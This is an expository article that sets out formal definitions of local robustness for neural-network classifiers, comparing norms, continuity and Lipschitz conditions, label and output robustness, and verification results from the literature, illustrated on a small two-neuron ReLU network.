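# Formal definitions of local and global robustness in neural networks

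## Networks, norms and the epsilon-delta pattern

A neural network is robust when small changes to its input barely change its output, or do not change the class it assigns. Robustness matters when a network's inputs contain measurement error or when someone could tamper with them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied it in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a neural-network prototype.

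Networks with good test results can lack this property. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the classifier assign it a different class of their choice. They found a change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, labelled every image in one altered set "ostrich"; the average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An input altered in this way is usually called an adversarial example.

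Whether a change causes errors depends on more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 200 units to zero with an average distortion of 0.065. Larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of the images. The network would therefore satisfy a requirement about typical changes of a given size but violate one about all changes of that size.

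More than a decade of work on defences has not removed the problem. NIST, the US standards institute, still describes machine-learning systems as vulnerable to attacks, and its taxonomy includes evasion, in which an attacker alters an input after training. Part of the difficulty may lie in the architecture. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks with random weights typically have adversarial examples at a Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d from the input x, where ‖x‖ is the length of x and d is the number of input coordinates. For d = 784, this is 1/28 of the length of the input, times a constant that depends on the architecture. A single gradient step reaches such a point with probability at least 0.95. The theorem concerns untrained networks of constant depth with smooth activations, so it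 does not establish how far training can fix the problem.

The learned maps are continuous in the mathematical sense, because there is a bound on how far each layer can stretch a change. Szegedy and colleagues give such a bound but call the maps "fairly discontinuous" in the same paper, and loose wording like this has caused some confusion about what goes wrong. Reading-group slides from Carnegie Mellon, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, have the more careful phrase that the classifier "isn't perceptually continuous", which refers to changes that look small to people. An exact version of "small change in, small change out" needs a measure of size for the input, another for the output, and a rule that links the two sizes.

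### Feed-forward ReLU networks

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. In the formulation of Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, with the letters slightly changed, layer i takes the vector x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ from the layer before and computes

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ⁱ⁾, then x⁽ⁱ⁾ = h(z⁽ⁱ⁾).

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the input, W⁽ⁱ⁾ is a matrix of weights, c⁽ⁱ⁾ is a vector of constants (the biases), and h is a non-linear activation function applied to each coordinate. The most common choice for h is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), h(t) = max(0, t). A neuron is active when its argument is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network is a chain of linear maps and added constants. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. A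 network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of activity.

A classifier network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin g(x) is the largest logit minus the second largest. With logits 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3, the network predicts the first class with a margin of 0.6.

"Confidence" has more than one meaning in this literature. Katz and colleagues use it for the logit itself, which is 2.0 in this example. Athavale and colleagues use it for the softmax value of the predicted class, which is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, or about 0.61 here. The class with the largest logit also has the largest softmax value, but a threshold on one quantity is not equivalent to a threshold on the other. To handle ties, Katz and colleagues assign a label only if its score strictly exceeds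 all the others, while Athavale and colleagues consider only confidences above 0.5, which rules out ties.

### The example network

Athavale and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. All biases are zero, and the weights are 1 except for a single −1. The function it computes is

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2).

They restrict both inputs to the interval from 0 to 1. The version used from here on takes the whole plane as its domain and adds a decision rule. With g = f − 1, an input belongs to class A if g > 0 and to class B if g ≤ 0. One can read f as the logit of A and the constant 1 as the logit of B. In this two-class setting, the sign of g indicates the class, so g = −1 at the origin means class B with a margin of 1.

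Two neurons give four patterns of activity, and each pattern has its own quarter of the plane:

- where x1 ≥ |x2|, both neurons contribute and f = 2·x1;
- where x2 ≥ |x1|, only the first contributes and f = x1 + x2;
- where −x2 ≥ |x1|, only the second contributes and f = x1 − x2;
- everywhere else, to the left, neither contributes and f = 0.

The formulas agree where the quarters meet, and f equals the largest of the four expressions at every point. An input therefore belongs to class B exactly when x1 ≤ 0.5, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1 all hold. The decision boundary, where g = 0, has three straight parts. A vertical segment joins (0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5). One ray runs up and to the left from the segment's upper end through (0, 1), and another runs down and to the left from its lower end through (0, −1). Class B is the region to the left of the boundary, a wedge with its tip cut off, and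 class A is everything to the right.

Two inputs will serve as test cases. At a = (1, 0) both neurons receive 1, so f = 2 and g = 1. At b = (0.2, 1) the first neuron receives 1.2 and the second −0.8, so f = 1.2 and g = 0.2. Both belong to class A, but b lies close to the upper ray. (If the two rays continued past the segment, they would meet exactly at a.)

### Measuring the size of a change

The change from an input x to another input x′ is v = x′ − x. Four measures of the size of v are common, and they can give different values even when v has only two coordinates, as the table shows for v = (−0.3, −0.4). A ball of radius δ around x is the set of all inputs x′ for which the size of v is at most δ.

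| Measure | How to compute it | Size of (−0.3, −0.4) | Ball of radius δ in the plane | Largest v1 + v2 in that ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | sum of the absolute coordinates | 0.7 | diamond with corners δ from the centre | δ |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | disc | about 1.41·δ |
| l∞ | largest absolute coordinate | 0.4 | square with side 2δ | 2·δ |
| l0 | number of non-zero coordinates | 2 | for δ = 1, the two axis-parallel lines through the centre | no limit |

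Adding this change to a gives (0.7, −0.4), where g = 0.4 and the class is still A. Adding it to b gives (−0.1, 0.6), where g = −0.5 and the class is B. Whether the second result counts against the network depends on the norm. With a radius of 0.4, the change is on the edge of the l∞ ball, which counts as inside, but it is outside the l1 and l2 balls. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as parts of the robustness specification, and notes that neither l2 nor l∞ perfectly models human perception.

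The gap between the measures widens with dimension, so a radius means little unless its norm is named. If every pixel of an MNIST image changes by 0.1, the l∞ size is 0.1, the l2 size is 2.8, the l1 size is 78.4 and the l0 size is 784. The distortion that Szegedy and colleagues report for MNIST is the l2 size divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so a distortion of 0.065 corresponds to an l2 size of about 1.8.

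The l0 measure is the only one of the four that is not a norm. Doubling v doubles the other three sizes but leaves the l0 size at 2. The l0 measure counts how many coordinates change but does not limit how much each one changes, so the l0 ball of radius 1 around b contains (0.2, 1000).

The last column of the table is an instance of the dual norm. Suppose a score depends linearly on the input, with weight vector w, so that a change v shifts it by the inner product ⟨w, v⟩, the sum of the products wᵢ·vᵢ. The dual norm of w is the largest shift that a change of size 1 can cause. For an lp norm on the changes the dual is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and

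max of ⟨w, v⟩ over ‖v‖ₚ ≤ δ equals δ·‖w‖_q.

The norms l1 and l∞ are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual. In the quarter that contains b, f has weights w = (1, 1). Under l∞, the worst change moves each coordinate by δ in the direction of its weight's sign. The shifts add up to 2·δ, which is δ times the l1 norm of w. Under l1, the sizes of the shifts can total at most δ, so the shifts add up to at most δ, which is δ times the l∞ norm of w.

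Zhao uses the same formula to explain how imperceptible changes can add up. If each of 784 pixels has a weight of size 0.01 and can change by at most 0.1, one pixel can shift the score by at most 0.001, but all of them together can shift it by up to 0.784. Random noise does not produce a shift this large because its contributions mostly cancel. The calculation is exact only for a linear score, though a ReLU network is linear as long as the change stays inside one of its pieces.

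### Continuity, uniform continuity and Lipschitz continuity

Calculus already has a way to link the two sizes. A function f is continuous at x if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

For a network with several outputs, a norm of the output change replaces the absolute value. The definition requires that for every output tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is an input radius δ > 0 that keeps the output change within ε. A function is continuous on a domain if this holds at every point in the domain, and δ may depend on the point. For the square function on the real line with ε = 1, a δ of just under 0.005 works at x = 100, but x = 10,000 needs a δ about a hundred times smaller.

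Uniform continuity removes this dependence by requiring, for every ε > 0, a single δ > 0 that works for all pairs x and x′ in the domain. The square function is not uniformly continuous on the whole real line, because its graph grows steeper without limit.

Lipschitz continuity also fixes the exchange rate between the two sizes. It requires a number L such that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′ in the domain.

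The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f, and its value depends on the norm. Every Lipschitz function is uniformly continuous, since δ = ε/L works for every ε > 0 when L > 0, and any δ > 0 works when L = 0 because the function is constant. But not every uniformly continuous function is Lipschitz. The square root is uniformly continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the distance moved, and this ratio grows without bound closer to 0.

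The example network satisfies all three definitions. ReLU never enlarges a difference between its arguments, so the two hidden neurons change by at most |v1 + v2| and |v1 − v2|. These two numbers add up to twice the larger of |v1| and |v2|, hence

|f(x + v) − f(x)| ≤ 2·‖v‖∞.

No smaller factor is sufficient, because the step (0.1, 0) from a raises f by 0.2. The Lipschitz constant under l∞ is therefore 2, so δ = ε/2 works for every ε at every input.

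This constant describes the steepest part of the domain and can mislead elsewhere. In the l∞ ball of radius 0.4 around (−1, 0), f is 0 throughout, so the local Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for that neighbourhood, is 0. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* briefly makes this objection, arguing that a global constant is not a very persuasive explanation of failures near particular images.

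### Some δ or a stated δ

Continuity requires that some positive δ exists for each ε, but that δ can be as small as one billionth, or smaller. Every ReLU network is Lipschitz, and therefore continuous, because each layer consists of a linear map, an added constant and a ReLU. This includes AlexNet, even though small changes to an image can make it misclassify the image as an ostrich. Continuity therefore cannot distinguish networks that resist small changes from networks that do not.

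Robustness definitions start from a δ stated in advance, for instance from the known error of a sensor. Suppose the input may change by up to 0.3 in the l∞ norm and the output may move by at most 0.5. The network fails this requirement at b because the change (−0.3, −0.3) leads to (−0.1, 0.7), where f has fallen from 1.2 to 0.6. The failure does not contradict continuity at b, which allows a δ smaller than the required 0.3, and δ = 0.25 keeps the output within 0.5.

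Robustness does not imply continuity either, because continuity requires a suitable δ for every ε > 0, while a robustness requirement fixes a single ε. Rounding the output of the example network to the nearest 0.1 produces a function with jumps, which is not continuous. An input change of l∞ size 0.1 still changes the rounded output by at most 0.3 (0.2 from f and 0.1 from rounding), so the function meets the requirement δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 at every point. Katz and colleagues want δ to be large and ε small, and expect the two to depend on each other. They also note that a verification tool can search for the largest δ at which the label at a given input stays the same.

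The letters are easy to confuse because authors swap them. Szegedy and colleagues write ε for the input radius, as does Zhao. Zhao also uses δ for the change itself, so his condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε corresponds to ‖v‖ ≤ δ in the notation above. Katz and colleagues follow the older usage from calculus, with δ on the input side and ε on the output side.

| | Input radius | Change to the input | Output tolerance |
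|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | ε | r | no symbol |
| Zhao | ε | δ | no symbol |
| Katz and colleagues | δ | no symbol | ε |
| Convention from here on | δ | v = x′ − x | ε |

Definitions also vary between strict and non-strict inequalities, sometimes within one paper. Katz and colleagues require a distance of at most δ in two definitions and less than δ in a third. From here on, balls include their boundary, and an output change of exactly ε is within tolerance.

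## Robustness at a single input

A local definition of robustness fixes one input x and a radius δ, and places a condition on every input within distance δ of x. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) collected four such conditions from the literature on training in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. To state them, let F_k(x) be the logit of class k, N(x) the predicted class, p_k(x) the softmax value of class k, and y the true class of x. The user chooses the constants δ, ε, η and L in advance.

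- Label robustness (δ): for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then N(x′) = N(x).
- Output robustness (δ, ε): for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then |F_k(x′) − F_k(x)| ≤ ε for every class k.
- Strong classification robustness (δ, η): for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then p_y(x′) ≥ η.
- Lipschitz robustness (δ, L): for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then |F_k(x′) − F_k(x)| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for every class k.

x′ is the only input that varies in these formulas. A single x′ that breaks the condition disproves the property, but a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs.

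Casadio and colleagues trace each condition to a training method. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples under their original labels, aims for label robustness. They interpret adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbation that an attack can find, as aiming for output robustness. Picking the class with the largest score is not differentiable, so gradient-based training cannot use label robustness directly. DL2, a system that turns logical conditions into training losses, instead requires the true class's score to be at least a threshold η, set to 0.52.

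Lipschitz robustness only compares x with other points in the ball, so it is weaker than a bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which covers all pairs of points in the ball. In the example network, take x = (−1, 0) and δ = 1 in the l∞ norm. The output at x is 0, and within the ball it never exceeds the distance from x, so L = 1 is sufficient. But the output rises from 0.8 to 1 between (−0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1), which are both in the ball and 0.1 apart, so the local Lipschitz constant is 2.

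### The definitions on the example network

The network predicts class A at the test inputs a = (1, 0) and b = (0.2, 1), and we assume that A is correct. The logits are f for A and 1 for B, so the softmax value of A is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g = f − 1. The table uses l∞ balls, a tolerance of ε = 0.5 and a threshold of η = 0.52.

| Input and radius | Lowest g in the ball | Label robustness | Largest change in f | Output robustness | Lowest softmax value of A | Strong classification robustness |
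|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, δ = 0.2 | 0.6 | holds | 0.4 | holds | 0.65 | holds |
| a, δ = 0.4 | 0.2 | holds | 0.8 | fails | 0.55 | holds |
| b, δ = 0.08 | 0.04 | holds | 0.16 | holds | 0.51 | fails |
| b, δ = 0.2 | −0.2 | fails | 0.4 | holds | 0.45 | fails |

Lipschitz robustness with L = 2 holds in every row, and any smaller L fails in every row.

Neither label robustness nor output robustness implies the other. At input a with δ = 0.4, the score of A changes by more than the tolerance but stays above that of B. At input b with δ = 0.2, a score change within the tolerance is enough to cross the decision boundary.

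Casadio and colleagues illustrate the same disagreement with two hypothetical images of a handwritten 7. The definitions tend to agree on the first image, which the network labels 7 with a probability of 85%. A drop to 83% is small and keeps the label, while a drop to 45% is large and changes the label to 9. The second image has a probability of 51%. A rise to 91% keeps the label despite a large change in output, and a fall to 49% changes the label despite a tiny one. They conclude that label robustness gives both false alarms and missed problems on uncertain images. This is right if a person or another program uses the probabilities. If the system acts only on the label, however, the fall from 51% to 49% is more serious, and label robustness detects it.

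Label robustness is also the easiest of the four definitions to interpret, since δ is its only constant. Casadio and colleagues consider Lipschitz robustness the most desirable and the hardest to interpret, because it is unclear how to understand a constant that relates pixel distances to output distances.

### Constant predictions and correct predictions

Label robustness does not depend on the true class. A network that labels every image "ostrich" is label robust at every image, for every δ. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate three conditions under which a perturbed input x′ counts as a successful attack. With c(x) for the true class of x, they are:

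- prediction change: N(x′) ≠ N(x);
- corrupted instance: N(x′) ≠ c(x);
- error region: N(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Label robustness at x means that the prediction does not change within δ. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses other names. Its "constant-in-the-ball" risk is the probability that a random x has a corrupted instance within the radius, and its "exact-in-the-ball" risk is the probability that a random x has a point of the error region within the radius. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) shows which terms in the two vocabularies correspond. "Constant" is slightly misleading because the ball includes x, where the prediction must also be correct.

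The three conditions coincide when the network classifies x correctly and the true class is constant throughout the ball. The first assumption makes prediction change and corrupted instance equivalent, and the second makes corrupted instance and error region equivalent. Both often hold for photographs, as when the network classifies the original correctly and the changes are too small to see.

The example network shows that label robustness can differ from correctness when the true class is not constant in the ball. Suppose first that the true boundary is the network's own boundary, so that every prediction is correct. At b with δ = 0.2, label robustness still fails, because the ball contains (0, 0.8), which the network correctly assigns to class B. Now suppose instead that the true class is A only where x1 > 0.9. At a with δ = 0.2, label robustness holds because the network predicts A throughout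 the ball and is right at a, but the network is wrong at (0.85, 0), where the true class is B.

Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case with inputs made of n bits. A parity function adds up a chosen set of bits and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Flipping any one of these bits changes the true class, so a classifier that computes the parity perfectly has the maximum constant-in-the-ball risk, 1, at a radius of one flip. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that once the ball covers the whole space, a constant function minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true function minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

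A classifier can also look far more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues study conjunctions, rules that return 1 only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and the learned rule lists 100, including those 4. In a random input, about 50 of the 100 bits are 0, so an attacker must flip about 50 bits to change the prediction from 0 to 1. But about 2 of the 4 bits in the true rule are 0, and flipping only those makes the true class 1 while the prediction stays at 0. Their theorem shows that reaching an error in this case takes at most 5 flips on average.

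Both groups prefer the error-region definition for theory, but it requires the true class of every point in the ball, and a dataset gives only the class of x. Checking the corrupted-instance definition requires only the network and the label of x, and checking the prediction-change definition requires only the network. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the property-specification language Vehicle, requires the network to output the image's true label at every point in the ball with valid pixel values, so a misclassified image fails at every radius. Casadio and colleagues argue for comparing with the network's own output at x, so that a robustness condition does not also measure accuracy.

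### The wording of the ISO/IEC standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. In Part 1, a technical report, ISO/IEC (2021) define robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". This definition includes neither a perturbation set nor a tolerance, so nobody could verify that a network meets it as it stands.

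Part 2, on formal methods, is closer to the definitions above. ISO/IEC (2023) define stability there as the extent to which the output "remains the same when its inputs are changed", and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. A classifier meets the standard's stability criterion if it makes the same decision throughout the domain. When the domain is a ball, this is label robustness. The standard's example of a local property starts from a correctly classified image of a car and requires the label "car" for all rotations within 5 degrees, so the label must be correct as well as constant. One note to the definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input change is informative, which looks like a mistake.

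A draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, uses "stability" only for "invariant output under specified perturbations on input" (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood. This is close to output robustness, although the same sentence also mentions variation in the model's confidence. ISO/IEC list the final draft as registered for formal approval.

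### Implications between the definitions

Lipschitz robustness (δ, L) implies output robustness (δ, Lδ). If x′ is within δ of x, every logit changes by at most L·‖x′ − x‖ ≤ Lδ. At b, for instance, L = 2 and δ = 0.25 give a tolerance of 0.5.

The same argument works at every smaller radius, and the resulting family of statements is equivalent to Lipschitz robustness:

Lipschitz robustness (δ, L) holds at x if and only if output robustness (r, Lr) holds at x for every r ≤ δ.

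For the "only if" part, a point x′ within r ≤ δ of x is also within δ, so the logits change by at most L·‖x′ − x‖ ≤ Lr. For the "if" part, take any x′ within δ of x and let r be its distance from x. Output robustness (r, Lr) then bounds the change by Lr = L·‖x′ − x‖. Output robustness at radius δ alone does not guarantee the tighter bounds at smaller radii.

Output robustness protects the label only where the margin is large enough. Let k be the predicted class at x and j any rival, and suppose that every logit moves by less than ε between x and x′. If the margin at x is at least 2ε, then

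F_k(x′) > F_k(x) − ε ≥ F_j(x) + ε > F_j(x′),

so k still wins at x′. The factor 2 is there because the winner can fall while a rival rises. With logits 2.0 and 1.4, the margin is 0.6, and movements of 0.3 in opposite directions produce a tie at 1.7. Under the convention that a change of exactly ε is within tolerance, the margin must therefore be strictly greater than 2ε. Combined with Lipschitz robustness, the condition becomes a margin greater than 2Lδ, and methods that turn a bound on L into a certified radius rely on this.

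The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At a with δ = 0.4, f changes by up to 0.8 and the margin is 1, less than the 1.6 the condition requires. The label still does not change, because the competing logit is constant at 1 and the margin therefore shrinks by at most 0.8.

Strong classification robustness implies label robustness when η > 0.5 and the scores are softmax values. Softmax values are non-negative and add up to 1, so if the true class has more than 0.5, every other class has less. This holds at every point in the ball, including x, so the prediction is constant and equal to y. At η = 0.5, two classes can tie. Below 0.5, the true class can meet the threshold without having the highest score. For example, if the true class has 0.45 and the others have 0.50 and 0.05, it meets η = 0.4 but comes second. The converse is false, since a network with values of 0.4 for the true class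 and 0.3 for each of two others throughout the ball has a constant, correct label but fails every threshold above 0.4.

### Output robustness without a small Lipschitz constant

Output robustness does not limit how steep a function is. Consider the function

h(t) = a·sin(t/a²) with a = 0.01.

The function f(t) = a·sin(t/a²) with a = 0.01 takes values between −0.01 and 0.01, so two outputs never differ by more than 0.02. Output robustness (δ, 0.02) therefore holds at every input for every δ. The slope is (1/a)·cos(t/a²), which reaches 100 at t = 0, so Lipschitz robustness at 0 fails for every L below 100 on any ball around 0. As a decreases, the maximum output difference, 2a, shrinks while the slope at 0, 1/a, grows.

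A network with two ReLU neurons can behave similarly. The function max(0, 100t) − max(0, 100t − 0.02) is 0 for negative t, rises to 0.02 between t = 0 and t = 0.0002, and stays there. Its output never varies by more than 0.02, but at t = 0, L must be at least 100.

Casadio and colleagues make a stronger claim, that some output-robust models are not Lipschitz robust for any L. They argue that, for any fixed L, one can choose x′ close enough to x to violate the Lipschitz inequality. The claim is true if the model can be any function. The function √|t| satisfies output robustness (1, 1) at t = 0, but its output is more than L times the distance from 0 whenever 0 < |t| < 1/L². A function with a jump at x also violates the inequality for every L.

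The argument does not apply to ReLU networks. Along any straight line from x, the output of such a network is linear at first, so the ratio of output change to distance stays constant near x. Every ReLU network is also Lipschitz, so some finite L works at every input, though it may be far too large to be useful. A ReLU network can therefore fail Lipschitz robustness only for an L fixed in advance. The same is true after a softmax or a clamp that cuts scores off at fixed limits, because both operations have finite Lipschitz constants. The claim is correct as a matter of logic, but it does not describe the networks in the same paper's experiments.

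### Casadio and colleagues' comparison

Casadio and colleagues tested how the definitions relate in practice, using two ten-class sets of greyscale images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a reduced version of GTSRB (German traffic signs). For each dataset, they trained one network with the ordinary loss and three more with an added penalty for violating strong classification, output and Lipschitz robustness respectively. They then measured how often each condition held by random sampling, by running an attack, and by trying to prove it with the verifier Marabou.

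Random sampling was nearly useless for finding violations. It put output robustness at 100% and strong classification robustness above 98%, because random points in a high-dimensional ball seldom land on the ones that violate these conditions. Under attack, networks trained for Lipschitz robustness were more robust than networks trained for output robustness, whichever of the two conditions the attack targeted.

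The Marabou experiments used a hidden layer of 30 neurons instead of 100 and tested 200 images per dataset, with δ = 0.1 in the l∞ norm, ε = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images at which each property held. Label robustness here requires the network to predict the true label.

| Network trained with | Fashion-MNIST: label | Fashion-MNIST: output | Fashion-MNIST: Lipschitz | GTSRB: label | GTSRB: output | GTSRB: Lipschitz |
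|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong classification penalty | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output penalty | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 34.0 | 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

The Lipschitz penalty raised output robustness on Fashion-MNIST from 0.5% to 100% and slightly lowered accuracy. In the wider networks used in the attack experiments, test accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.6%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a verifier prove a weaker one. The comparison between the output and Lipschitz penalties, which used one network of each kind per dataset, supports this.

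Lipschitz robustness, which scored the zeros, was tested with a stricter limit on output change than the output condition. With δ = 0.1, L = 10 limits the change to 1 at the edge of the ball and to less inside it, while the output condition allowed a change of 10 everywhere. An L of 100 would have matched that tolerance. By the dual-norm formula, L = 10 also requires the absolute values of each logit's 784 slopes at a Fashion-MNIST image to add up to at most 10, an average of about 0.013 per pixel. Casadio and colleagues add that Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so the zeros may partly reflect the limits of the tool. They are not evidence that these networks lack a finite L.

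The margin condition explains why the same network has 100% output robustness but 34% label robustness. A tolerance of 10 per score guarantees an unchanged label only where the margin exceeds 20.

The strong classification penalty barely helped, and the set-up may be partly responsible. Marabou could not handle softmax, so the networks produced scores clamped to the range from −100 to 100, but the threshold in the penalty stayed at 0.52. On this scale, the true class can score 0.6, which is above the threshold, while another class scores 5, so the implication proved above for softmax values does not apply.

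### Five points in a collision-avoidance network

Katz and colleagues had compared label and output robustness for use in verification four years earlier. Label robustness needs a separate δ for each point, because a point near a boundary between two classes can be robust only within a tiny radius, even in a good network. Output robustness also makes sense at such points, and a single pair (δ, ε) may work for all points. They therefore considered it better for local checks, but left open how to choose the points and the two constants.

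They tested it on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has 300 ReLU neurons, with their solver Reluplex. The solver receives the negation of the property, so it searches for an input within δ of x at which some output changes by ε or more. The property fails if the solver finds such an input and holds if it proves that none exists. Since x is fixed, the search needs only one copy of the network. The table gives the result at five arbitrary inputs for δ = 0.018, with the running time on a single machine.

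| Point | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails, 5 s | fails, 7,548 s | holds, 38,161 s |
| 2 | holds, 1,272 s | holds, 989 s | holds, 747 s |
| 3 | holds, 460 s | holds, 480 s | holds, 400 s |
| 4 | fails, 17 s | holds, 774 s | holds, 512 s |
| 5 | holds, 1,479 s | holds, 1,115 s | holds, 934 s |

The verdicts give bounds on the largest output change in each ball. At point 1 it is at least 0.02 but less than 0.03, at point 4 it is between 0.01 and 0.02, and at the other points it is below 0.01. Whether point 1 counts as robust therefore depends on the chosen ε. An output change of 0.02 within a distance of 0.018 also rules out Lipschitz robustness at point 1 for any L below about 1.11.

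The running time also depends on ε. At point 1, Reluplex took five seconds to find a violation of the tightest tolerance, over two hours for the middle one, and more than ten hours to prove that the loosest one holds. This is probably because inputs with a change of 0.01 are common in this ball and those with a change of 0.02 are rare, so the solver has to search much more of the ball before it can decide. Splitting the work across five machines reduced the ten hours to about two and a half.

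## Perturbation sets and subspaces

The four local definitions use a ball only to specify which inputs count as perturbations of x, and any other set of inputs can replace it. Let U(x) be the perturbation set of x, which contains every input that counts as a perturbation of x. The condition x′ ∈ U(x) then replaces ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ in each definition. For example, label robustness on U(x) requires N(x′) = N(x) for all x′ in U(x).

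*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines label robustness in this general form before specialising to l∞ balls. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) informally describes the perturbation set as the examples "considered to be equivalent to x". Choosing U(x) therefore means claiming that, for the given task, every point in the set has the same true class.

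All four definitions have the form "for all x′ in U(x), some condition on x and x′ holds". Robustness on U(x) therefore implies robustness on every subset V(x), with the same ε, η or L, and an input in V(x) that violates the condition disproves robustness on every set that contains V(x). For the same reason, a network is robust on a union of sets exactly when it is robust on each of them.

This property, monotonicity, lets a verifier that only handles boxes prove robustness on a set of another shape by enclosing the set in a box and verifying the box. If the proof fails, the result is inconclusive, because the violating input may lie in the box but outside the set.

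### Comparing balls in different norms

For a change v with d coordinates,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d·‖v‖∞.

In d dimensions, the largest squared coordinate of a vector v is at most the sum of its squared coordinates, which is at most d times the largest. Taking square roots gives ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖2 ≤ √d·‖v‖∞. The l2 ball of radius δ therefore lies inside the l∞ ball of radius δ, which lies inside the l2 ball of radius √d·δ.

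For MNIST images, d = 784 and √d = 28. Robustness on the l∞ ball of radius 0.1 implies robustness on the l2 ball of radius 0.1, but an l2 ball must have radius 2.8 to contain that l∞ ball. Robustness on the l2 ball of radius 1 therefore guarantees robustness only on the l∞ ball of radius 1/28, or about 0.036.

Neither inequality can be tightened, because a change to a single pixel has the same size in both norms, while an equal change to every pixel is 28 times larger in l2 than in l∞. The l∞ ball of radius 0.1 excludes a change of 0.2 to one pixel. The l2 ball of radius 1 allows that pixel to go from black to white, but excludes a change of 0.1 to every pixel.

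The two test inputs of the example network show the smallest and largest possible ratios of l2 to l∞ distance from the decision boundary for d = 2. At a = (1, 0), the shortest path to the boundary changes only x1 and has length 0.5 in both norms. At b = (0.2, 1), the shortest path changes both coordinates equally and has length 0.1 in l∞ and 0.141 in l2, a ratio of √2.

### Robustness within a subspace

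A ball allows changes in every direction, but some disturbances have only a few. If several sensors share a power supply, for example, a voltage error may add the same amount to every reading. A linear subspace S is a set of changes that is closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and its dimension m is the number of independent directions in it. The perturbation set is then

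U(x) = {x + v : v is in S and ‖v‖₂ ≤ δ}.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measures robustness along a subspace S by the length r_S of the shortest perturbation v in S that changes the label. A perturbation that lands exactly on the decision boundary counts as changing the label. When S is the whole space, this length is written r. Because the whole space contains S, r_S is never smaller than r.

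When the margin is linear, r_S has a closed form. Suppose that g(x + v) = g(x) + ⟨w, v⟩ and that g(x) is positive. Let P_S w be the projection of w onto S, that is, the vector in S closest to w. The remainder w − P_S w is perpendicular to every v in S, so it does not affect the margin, and ⟨w, v⟩ = ⟨P_S w, v⟩. This inner product is at least −‖P_S w‖₂·‖v‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so

g(x + v) ≥ g(x) − ‖P_S w‖₂·‖v‖₂.

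The margin stays positive as long as ‖v‖₂ < g(x)/‖P_S w‖₂. The change v = −g(x)·P_S w/‖P_S w‖₂² has exactly this length and brings the margin to zero. The case of a negative g works the same way with the signs reversed, hence

r_S = |g(x)| / ‖P_S w‖₂.

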